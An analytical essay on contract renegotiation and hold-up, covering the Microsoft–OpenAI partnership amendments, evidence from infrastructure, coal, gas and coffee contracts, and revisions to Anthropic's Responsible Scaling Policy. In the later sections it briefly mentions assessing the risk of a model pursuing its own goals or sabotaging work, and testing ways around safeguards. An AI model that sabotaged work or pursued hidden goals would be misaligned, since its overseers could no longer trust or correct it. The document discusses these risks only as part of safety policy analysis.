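When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, neither company had yet sunk much into the relationship. OpenAI needed money and computing power, and Microsoft wanted OpenAI's technology. The original agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to technology related to OpenAI's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Each company also came to pay the other a share of its AI revenue. CNBC reported that Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's sales of products such as ChatGPT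 subscriptions.

According to SiliconANGLE, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023. By then OpenAI had built its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and needed far more capital. OpenAI gave up the right to buy computing power elsewhere, but Microsoft committed billions of dollars more in return, so it wasn't necessarily exploiting OpenAI.

The companies ended that exclusivity in January 2025. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it new computing orders before going to another supplier. It also remained the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other software uses the models. By then Microsoft had made most of its investment in OpenAI, and OpenAI's services depended on Azure.

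Microsoft gave up little in January, because its right of first refusal let it keep any order it wanted. OpenAI could now buy elsewhere the capacity that Microsoft did not want to supply. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) recounts that OpenAI arranged that summer to run services on Google's cloud.

### The October 2025 recapitalisation

Later in 2025, Microsoft was reportedly withholding its consent to OpenAI's restructuring because of the AGI clause, and OpenAI was short of time. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* reports that OpenAI had to convert the business and settle its disagreements with Microsoft to secure billions of dollars from SoftBank. But the clause also gave OpenAI some leverage.

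Microsoft agreed to the conversion in October and held about 27% of OpenAI afterward, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, so the difference reflects new investors rather than a concession by Microsoft. Microsoft held 49% in 2023, but OpenAI limited investors' profits then, so that figure is not directly comparable to the 27%.

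According to its announcement, OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and extended Microsoft's licence through 2032. Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. The companies set these thresholds far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

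In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing orders. OpenAI could also develop products with other companies, sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and release some models for anyone to download. Microsoft's licence no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware, but it covered models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not specify the guardrails or who would judge whether they were appropriate.

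These changes probably made the two companies better off in total. They released SoftBank's money, opened new markets to OpenAI and gave Microsoft a large order. But OpenAI had a deadline and couldn't wait as long as Microsoft, so it had less time to hold out for better terms.

### The dispute over Amazon

The new terms soon caused a dispute. On February 27, 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that Amazon's cloud would be the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI would use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon would invest $50 billion. Claw Times reports that $35 billion of the investment depended on further conditions.

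The October agreement had reserved API products made with other companies for Azure while allowing non-API products on any cloud. Frontier did not fit neatly into either category. On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that Azure was still the exclusive home of "stateless" OpenAI APIs, in a statement quoted by Carey (2026), in *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*. A stateless interface treats each request separately. Agents often need a record of what they have already done, and OpenAI and Amazon were developing a "stateful" system to keep one. They said that it would work around the Microsoft contract, according to Jackson (2026), in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?*

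Microsoft executives reportedly thought this unworkable (Network World, *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test*, 2026). On March 18, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies (Reuters, in The Financial Express, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50b Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal*, 2026). "We will sue them if they breach it," an unnamed Microsoft source told the Financial Times, referring to the contract. Publicly, Microsoft said it was confident that OpenAI would meet its obligations (Business Today, *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal*, 2026), and BTW Media notes that talks continued.

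Microsoft did not sue. On April 27, the companies made the argument about Frontier irrelevant by letting OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI still has to offer them first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft at the old percentage, up to a new cap that the companies did not disclose in the announcement.

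Both companies had a lot at stake by then. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, and Microsoft was adding capacity to meet such orders. OpenAI wanted Amazon's money and customers but still ran much of its business on Azure. Tom's Hardware suggests OpenAI may have accepted the April terms to secure Amazon's investment.

### Mutual adaptation or alternating pressure

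The available evidence on each of the signs of pressure is uneven.

| Amendment | Improved outside options | Investments already sunk | Joint gain | Reported threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI's, if other clouds had capacity to sell | Microsoft's money; OpenAI's work on Azure | Probably rose, since OpenAI could buy what Microsoft declined to supply | None in the accounts above |
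| October 2025 | No clear improvement for Microsoft; SoftBank's offer still required OpenAI to settle | The same, on a larger scale | Probably rose | Microsoft reportedly withheld approval; some OpenAI executives saw the AGI clause as leverage |
| April 2026 | OpenAI had Amazon; Microsoft had Anthropic and models of its own | Microsoft's capacity and investment; OpenAI's services on Azure | Probably rose, since OpenAI could reach other clouds' customers | Microsoft reportedly considered suing |

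On one reading, the companies changed their contract because it no longer suited the market. OpenAI wanted more than one supplier, and Microsoft wanted models from other sources too. As a large shareholder, Microsoft also benefits if OpenAI sells more through Amazon. Wes Miller, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that the April deal was partly an acknowledgement by both companies that neither was clearly in the lead any more. His colleague David Berry saw a general shift towards using several models and suppliers to avoid lock-in.

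The other reading is that the companies took turns exploiting each other. In October, Microsoft used its veto while OpenAI was waiting for SoftBank's money. In February, OpenAI signed with Amazon before Microsoft had agreed. OpenAI accounted for almost half of Microsoft's order backlog, so Microsoft could hardly risk losing it as a customer. Microsoft then threatened to sue while much of Amazon's investment was still conditional, and it no longer had to share its revenue.

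The January amendment looks like adaptation, since OpenAI gained something valuable and Microsoft gave up little. The case for pressure is strongest for the October renegotiation. Microsoft reportedly withheld something OpenAI urgently needed, and got a longer licence and a very large order when it agreed. But much of its leverage came from the veto and the deadline rather than from OpenAI's sunk investment, so October is a better example of strategic renegotiation than of hold-up.

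The April renegotiation is the hardest to classify, because threatening to sue is different from threatening to stop performing. If Microsoft read the contract correctly, OpenAI was about to breach it, and Microsoft gave up a valid claim in exchange for better terms elsewhere. If Microsoft was wrong, it used a weak claim and the prospect of delay to get terms it had no right to. No court has decided whether Microsoft's reading was correct. An outsider would also need to know how much Microsoft saved by no longer paying OpenAI and how much it lost when exclusivity ended.

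Microsoft's later accounts show that the two companies still depend on each other. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. The next quarter brought $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. These figures are revenue rather than profit, so they don't show which company gained more from the April bargain.

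### When a partner feels cheated

Microsoft reportedly believed that the Amazon arrangement violated the "spirit, if not the letter" of its contract, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*. Hart and Moore's 2008 theory rests on the same distinction. A court can enforce the letter of a contract, which they call perfunctory performance, but not the spirit, or consummate performance, which includes the cooperation that makes a deal work well. For example, a judge can establish whether a caterer served food at a wedding, but not whether the cake was as good as it should have been.

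The theory treats a contract as a reference point for what each party feels entitled to. People accept an outcome they agreed to in advance, but if the contract permits several outcomes, each party may feel entitled to the one it likes best. A party that gets less feels cheated and "shades", meaning it does the job grudgingly without breaking the contract.

Suppose a contract lets the jam factory choose any price from 40 to 60, and it chooses 40. The glassworks feels cheated of 20. If θ is the fraction of a grievance that a party turns into harm to its partner, and θ is one half, the glassworks shades enough to cost the jam factory 10. A price of 50 would not prevent the loss. Each firm would then feel cheated of 10 and cost the other 5. For any price in the range, the total loss is

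*θ* × (highest price − lowest price)

so a single fixed price would avoid shading altogether. But a fixed price of 40 would stop the firms from trading if the glassworks' costs rose to 50. The parties therefore have to balance the benefit of flexibility against the resentment it causes.

Renegotiation can bring back the resentment that a fixed price was meant to avoid. In one version of the theory, proposing a new price, even for a good reason, makes every other price seem possible too. Each side may then demand the whole gain from the relationship. Parties who expect this may keep a term they both know is wasteful.

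### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested these ideas on 328 students in Zurich. In the main version, each student played a buyer or a seller for 15 rounds, with a new partner chosen at random each time. The product was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. On average, it cost the seller 20 to make in four rounds out of five and 80 in the others. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

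Before anyone knew the cost, the buyer chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible one with a range of prices. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. If the cost turned out to be high, the rigid price was too low to cover it, so trade failed and each player received 10. Under a flexible contract, the buyer could choose a price up to 140 after learning the cost, and trade always took place. If everyone cared only about money, buyers would always choose the flexible contract.

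Buyers chose rigid and flexible contracts equally often. When costs were low, sellers provided normal quality in 94% of rigid contracts but only 75% of flexible ones, even though buyers paid an average of 51.1 under flexible contracts and 40.7 under rigid ones. Buyers with flexible contracts had to pay at least 75 to get the quality they received under rigid ones. Over all rounds, buyers earned an average of 77.9 from rigid contracts and 68.9 from flexible ones. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that flexible contracts could have been more profitable with different numbers, for example if costs had been high more often.

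Individual behaviour mostly fitted the theory too. Of the 68 sellers in the main version, 24 provided low quality only under flexible contracts. Another 27 never provided low quality, which fits the theory but also fits plain self-interest.

In a further version, the researchers drew prices at random from earlier auctions instead of holding a new one. Prices were therefore similar, but sellers now often provided low quality under rigid contracts as well. *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, likewise finds that a contract stops serving as a reference point when its terms do not come from a competitive market. People seem to accept a low price more readily if competition produced it.

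This may help explain why the October 2025 agreement did not settle matters between Microsoft and OpenAI for long. They negotiated it when neither could easily replace the other, so neither had a market price to show that the terms were fair. However, the experiment did not include renegotiation, and companies may feel less resentment than students or show it less.

The April terms reduced the scope for disputes, but some friction remains. In November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, mainly to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI would receive no share of that sale because Microsoft no longer shares its revenue.

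According to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026), Microsoft has also been developing its own frontier models. Ordinary business reasons can explain both decisions, so neither is good evidence of shading. Real shading would be harder to see and could affect safety. A contract can require one company to report serious incidents to the other, but a court would struggle to tell whether the company's engineers had mentioned every early warning sign. A partner that felt cheated could become less forthcoming about these signs without breaching any term.

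## Evidence on renegotiation from other industries

Outsiders cannot determine why Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract because too much of their bargaining is private. Older industries offer hundreds of long-term contracts that researchers can compare. In at least one of these industries, researchers could distinguish partners who were unable to fulfill their contracts from partners who chose not to.

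### Infrastructure concessions in Latin America

A concession gives a private company the right to run a public service, such as a water network or a toll road, usually for 15 to 30 years. The company pays for the investment and charges users, while the government keeps ownership of the assets. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) analyses nearly 1,000 concessions that 17 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between the mid-1980s and 2000. It counts only significant changes to the terms as renegotiations and excludes price adjustments that the contract already provided for.

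Governments and operators renegotiated 30% of these concession contracts. The rate was 74% in water and sanitation, 55% in transport, 10% in energy and 1% in telecommunications. On average, the renegotiation came 2.2 years after the government awarded the contract. The operator alone asked to renegotiate in 61% of cases, the government alone in 26%, and both together in the rest.

Renegotiation usually favored operators. It raised the prices users paid in 62% of cases and lowered them in 19%. Operators were able to delay promised investments in 69% of cases and reduce them in 62%.

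Guasch attributes the low renegotiation rates in telecommunications and energy partly to competition. If one telephone company threatened to leave, the government could turn to another, but a city seldom had a second water company.

Many operators seem to have planned to renegotiate from the start. A bidder could win by promising more than it could afford, then ask for better terms once its competitors had gone. In one Latin American water concession, the winner offered the government several times as much as the next bidder and asked to renegotiate shortly afterwards. The concession was eventually abandoned. Governments could have refused such requests and let more concessions fail, but failures are politically embarrassing. Of 2,485 private infrastructure projects worldwide between 1990 and 2001, only 48 ended with the private company leaving.

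Some kinds of contract were much more likely to change than others.

| Feature of the concession | Share renegotiated | Alternative | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government chose the bidder offering users the lowest price | 60% | Government chose the bidder offering it the highest payment | 11% |
| Operator had to make particular investments | 70% | Operator had to achieve particular results | 18% |
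| Contract capped prices | 42% | Contract allowed a set rate of return | 13% |
| No regulatory body existed | 61% | A regulatory body existed | 17% |

These comparisons can be misleading, because a feature that was common in water concessions would seem to make renegotiation more likely even if it had no effect. Guasch therefore also estimated the effects of many factors together. The features in the left-hand column still made renegotiation more likely, as did economic crises, elections and corruption.

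A low rate of renegotiation does not prove that a contract was good. Outside telecommunications, governments and operators renegotiated 46% of the concessions awarded by competitive bidding but only 8% of those negotiated directly with one company. Guasch argues that a company negotiating alone could get generous terms at the outset, so it had little left to ask for. A weak safety pledge might likewise go unchanged for years because it never required anything difficult.

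Governments could exploit operators too, for instance by refusing price increases that the contract allowed. According to Guasch, investors who feared this could demand a return 2 to 6 percentage points higher. An increase of 5 points would require users to pay about 20% more. Users bear this cost of expected hold-up even if the government never misbehaves.

The study does not establish how many of the renegotiations were opportunistic. Their number and speed suggest that many were, but an operator hit by a currency collapse may have had no choice.

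### Coal contracts and specific investment

If companies fear hold-up, they should want longer contracts when more of their investment is specific to one partner. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, tested this on 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities by comparing the length the parties committed to at signing with the importance of relationship-specific investments. The results strongly supported the prediction.

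Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, studied another set of mines and utilities and found that contracts were longer where mines had invested in specific coal reserves and utilities had built generating units for a particular coal. This largely confirmed the theory that parties sign longer contracts when their investments are specific to the relationship, although some of the study's other results went against it.

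Causation could also run the other way, since two companies that already expect to deal with each other for decades may be more willing to build side by side. To address this problem, Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, used a 1990 change in US environmental law that affected how utilities bought coal. Kacker compared how different groups of contracts changed after the law, and again found wide support for the theory.

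Anthropic's contracts fit the same pattern, since it can exit its deal for SpaceX's ordinary Nvidia chips more easily than its deal for the more specialised TPUs. The coal studies show that companies write contracts as if they feared hold-up, but not how often long contracts prevented it.

### The natural gas contracts of the 1970s and 1980s

The closest precedent for today's compute contracts is in the American natural gas industry, where pipeline companies signed long-term take-or-pay contracts during a shortage. *Efficient Contracting and Market Power* describes markets with few pipelines and few producers, both of which had to invest heavily at the start.

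Scott Masten and Keith Crocker argued in *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts* (1985) that take-or-pay terms with a well-chosen minimum payment let a buyer refuse gas when refusal is efficient, without a lawsuit. Suppose a pipeline has agreed to buy a batch of gas for 100, and the producer could sell the same gas elsewhere for 40. If the pipeline must pay 60 even when it refuses the batch, it will take the gas only if the gas is worth more than 40 to it. The gas then goes to whoever values it most, and the producer receives 100 either way.

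A minimum of 90 would be too high. Refusing the gas would save the pipeline only 10, so it would take gas worth 15 to it even though another buyer would have paid 40. Masten and Crocker found that price controls encouraged excessive minimums. Pipelines competing for scarce gas could not legally offer a higher price, so they offered stricter commitments.

Broadman and Toman (1986), in *Non-Price Provisions in Long-Term Natural Gas Contracts*, likewise traced the rigid terms of the 1970s to unmet demand created by price controls. But Hubbard and Weiner's model in *Regulation and long-term contracting in US natural gas markets* implies that take-or-pay terms are likely to emerge in any uncertain market, regulated or not.

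The US Congress began to loosen the controls in 1978. According to *Lenape Resources* (1997), a law journal note, pipelines seeking a steady supply signed risky long-term contracts, often at high prices. *Take or Pay Provisions in Producer Gas Sales Contracts* describes how some pipelines tried to keep flexibility by wording the terms that favoured them clearly and those that favoured producers, such as take-or-pay, ambiguously.

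In the 1980s, demand weakened and prices fell. The pipelines owed money for more high-priced gas than they could resell, and many did not pay. By the end of 1985 they had settled claims for $3.5 billion, but estimates put their remaining exposure at $6.5 billion, of which $1.4 billion was in litigation or court-ordered arbitration. The same estimates added $7.2 billion for 1986.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate pipelines, saw these liabilities as a major obstacle to competition. *Take-or-pay provisions in natural gas contracts* reports that the commission expected market pressure to make the parties renegotiate, and meanwhile promoted a system in which pipelines would carry gas for others. Customers could then buy cheaper gas directly from producers, which made it even harder for pipelines to resell their own gas. Canadian exporters also gave up favourable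 terms, under pressure from the US government and without much support from the Canadian government.

The producers had legally binding contracts, but many had to choose between a settlement and years in court. Their wells were already drilled, and a bankrupt pipeline would have paid them little. A take-or-pay term therefore protected a producer from a customer's change of mind much better than from a collapse of the whole market.

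Crocker and Masten (1988), in *Mitigating Contractual Hazards*, found that distorted terms made long contracts significantly more expensive for the parties bound by them, which led to shorter contracts.

Compute suppliers face no comparable price controls, so they can charge more during a shortage instead of insisting on an inefficiently high minimum commitment. But developers that fear running out of capacity may still accept larger minimums than they would otherwise. If demand for AI then falls short of expectations, several developers could need relief at once, and each supplier would have trouble finding other customers. It is unclear from the gas settlements how many pipelines could not pay and how many used the crisis to get out of a bad contract.

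### Coffee mills that could deliver but did not

Research on coffee exports has come closer to separating the two. Blouin and Macchiavello (2019), in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, studied 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Before the harvest, each mill agreed to sell coffee to a foreign buyer. A lender advanced the mill money against that agreement to buy coffee from farmers, and the buyer repaid the lender on delivery.

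Some contracts fixed the price in advance, while others tied it to the world price at delivery. If the world price rises unexpectedly, a mill with a fixed price can earn more by selling to someone else. It keeps its promise only if

*V* > (*s* − *f*) × *q*

where *V* is the value of keeping a good relationship with the buyer and lender, *s* is the market price at delivery, *f* is the fixed price and *q* is the quantity. A mill whose price follows the market has no such temptation.

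To measure unexpected price changes, Blouin and Macchiavello compared the market price at delivery with the futures price for that date when the parties signed. An unexpected rise of 10% increased defaults on fixed-price contracts by about 3 percentage points but had no detectable effect on defaults on contracts whose prices followed the market.

Mills might also have failed to deliver because a higher world price made the farmers' coffee too expensive for them. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at price jumps after the harvest, when mills had already paid nearly all their farmers and a higher price could only help them. Fixed-price deliveries due the week after a jump were about 12 percentage points more likely to end in default than those due the week before.

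"Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market" estimates that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic. For the upper figure, the default rate was 14.5% when prices had risen unexpectedly and 6.8% when they had not, and the difference of 7.7 points is 59% of the overall rate of 13%. The lower figure is based on price jumps after the harvest.

The records came from the lender, so Blouin and Macchiavello had to infer most broken sales contracts from loans that were unpaid or at least 90 days late. Other measures of default gave similar results. Nearly all the defaulting mills were still in business years later, which also suggests that few of them defaulted out of desperation.

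Courts almost never enforced these contracts, yet mills honoured most of them. Blouin and Macchiavello estimated that, for the median contract, the relationship was worth 44% of the contract's value. By the simple rule above, a mill with such a contract would gain from defaulting only if the market price exceeded the fixed price by more than 44%.

The risk of default hurt mills even when nobody defaulted. Buyers and lenders protected themselves by offering smaller contracts or tying prices to the market, which left mills short of credit or exposed to price swings. The median mill would have produced 19.7% more if contracts had been perfectly enforceable.

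### Whether contracts prevent hold-up in the laboratory

Companies choose their own contracts, so the most trusted partners may also get the most generous terms. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning contracts, as Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) did with 960 participants in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* Each participant's investment benefited their partner directly, as when the glassworks pays to develop a better jar for the jam factory.

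An option contract would give the jam factory the right to buy the jar at a set price. The factory would use that right only if the jar were good enough, so the glassworks would have a reason to invest. But if the firms can renegotiate, the jam factory can decline the option and then offer less for the same jar. Standard theory predicts that this makes the contract useless. In Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment, option contracts significantly increased investment compared with no contract, even when participants could renegotiate. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that people treated the original terms as a reference point for what was fair.

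Davis and Leider (2015), in *Contracts and Capacity Investment in Supply Chains*, tested a situation closer to building a data centre, in which a supplier had to decide whether to add capacity before anyone knew how much the retailer would need. In theory, a minimum purchase, a higher price for larger orders and a fixed fee for adding capacity could all produce the efficient investment, but in the experiment the fixed fee worked best. Participants tended to bargain towards a middling price per unit and neglect the contract's other term, but a wide range of fees still gave the supplier enough reason to build. A minimum payment may therefore fail to encourage investment because the parties set it badly.

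Better outside options did less to prevent underinvestment than theory predicts. *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004) reports an experiment in which the partner who did not invest could leave for a good alternative. In theory, the investor then has to match only that alternative and keeps any further gain, which makes the efficient investment worthwhile, but participants still invested too little.

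Joint ownership also did better than the standard theory predicts. Davis and Leider describe a 2008 experiment by Ernst Fehr, Susanne Kremhelmer and Klaus Schmidt in which it produced the best results. The participants' concern for fairness may explain this.

### How far the findings apply to AI

The market for AI computing has only a few large developers and suppliers, so it resembles the gas industry more than the coffee trade. A coffee mill can sell to any buyer at a published price. A developer that loses a gigawatt of capacity during a shortage has few alternatives, so its position is closer to that of a city with one water company. Averages are also less predictive with so few companies, because one unusually patient or aggressive executive could determine the outcome of a large share of contracts.

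Computing equipment loses value faster than gas. A producer can leave gas in the ground and sell it next year, but a chip that sits idle for a year loses part of its useful life. In a glut, a compute supplier would therefore have more reason than a gas producer to accept a lower payment quickly. During a shortage, the supplier can wait, because customers will use even old chips.

The amounts at stake in AI are also rising quickly. In the coffee model, higher stakes increase the gain from breaking a promise, but expected growth increases the value of staying on good terms. The two effects may roughly cancel out while both companies expect to do more business together. The risk of default is greater when a large contract is still running and one side no longer expects another.

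The concession contracts are the best guide to what happens to safety terms in renegotiation, because users depended on promises that they could not negotiate themselves. Governments were supposed to represent those users but often agreed to higher prices and less investment. Concessions fared much better when a regulator was in place, but voluntary safety terms often have no regulator.

The gas settlements also affected people outside the contracts. Landowners who had leased their land to producers for a share of the gas revenue sued for part of the settlement money, and courts disagreed about whether they were entitled to it. The landowners could base their claims on their leases, but members of the public usually have no contract that entitles them to a model's safety testing, and they may never learn if two companies shorten it to settle a dispute.

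## Safety pledges that a company makes alone

A company can weaken its own safety pledge without anyone's agreement. Employees, customers and legislators may trust it less afterwards, but none of them can hold it to the old wording. By contrast, Microsoft needed OpenAI's agreement to remove the AGI clause, and a gas pipeline company that stopped paying its producers had to settle with them or face them in court.

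### Why a sincere promise may not last

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the defences. People who expect this will ignore the announcement and build there. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

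A promise to pause AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The developer estimates a 20% chance of this happening and would lose 100 from a pause, so its average loss from the promise is 20. In return it gains 30, because cautious researchers accept its job offers and legislators see less need for strict rules. The promise is worth making, and the developer may intend to keep it.

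If the danger then appears, the developer has already received the 30. It would lose 100 by pausing and, say, 50 in trust by breaking the promise, so it breaks the promise. It had already allowed for this situation when it made the promise. Researchers and legislators who foresee this will give the promise little weight, so a developer that wants to be believed would itself gain from being unable to back out.

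The people who relied on the pledge are in a similar position to the glassworks. A researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge has made an investment that loses value if the company drops it. She can at least leave and take her skills with her, but members of the public who would be harmed by a dangerous model have nothing they can withdraw from the company.

Some revisions have nothing to do with time inconsistency. A developer should change its tests if it discovers that they were measuring the wrong thing, and it does not break its pledge by using an exception that was there from the beginning. To judge a revision, it therefore helps to know which exceptions the pledge already included and what the company has learned since.

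### The implied pause and the exception for rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises, in September 2023. If a model gained certain capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover.

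*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's early policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

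Both versions had an exception for rivals. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote, which let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund point out that the wider exception made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

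The wider exception made the pledge much weaker, because less careful rivals are common in a competitive industry, while an extreme emergency might never happen. A reader who saw only the policy's opening sentence would have thought the promise much firmer than it was.

Anthropic also made smaller changes to the policy. In October 2024, it disclosed a few cases in which it had not followed the letter of the policy. It had completed a round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned. The new version allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three and no longer specified the margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and said that the old timetable had led to rushed work. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed a rule after finding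 that it had broken it, and no one outside the company was in a position to object.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. That same month it removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating its safeguards than through a theft. If that is right, the change was an adaptation, but it also made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

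### What version 3.0 removed

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain, in an "affirmative case", how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

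Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher of the two research thresholds. It also changed the duty to produce an affirmative case into a recommendation to the whole industry and dropped the language that implied a pause.

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

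The second reason was that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

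All three stemmed from a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every developer should do.

| Version | If the required safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
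|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy the model | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | The strictest safeguards are recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |

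Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if other companies did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to raise them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and it promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals did.

### What replaced the pause

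Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The company describes the goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not as firm commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success. The company had aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It declared the goal met on October 6, 2026.

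The Risk Reports cover public models and any unreleased models that Anthropic decides pose significant new risks. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if an important part of the argument is that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway, which is the justification most likely to be abused.

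Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still contains promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

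Even Anthropic would find it hard to establish these conditions. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In a dispute over whether a supplier delivered its chips, a court can ask both sides for evidence. Under these promises, Anthropic itself judges evidence about its rivals that perhaps nobody else has, even though a delay would hurt its own business. If some competitors are careful and one is not, possibly neither promise applies.

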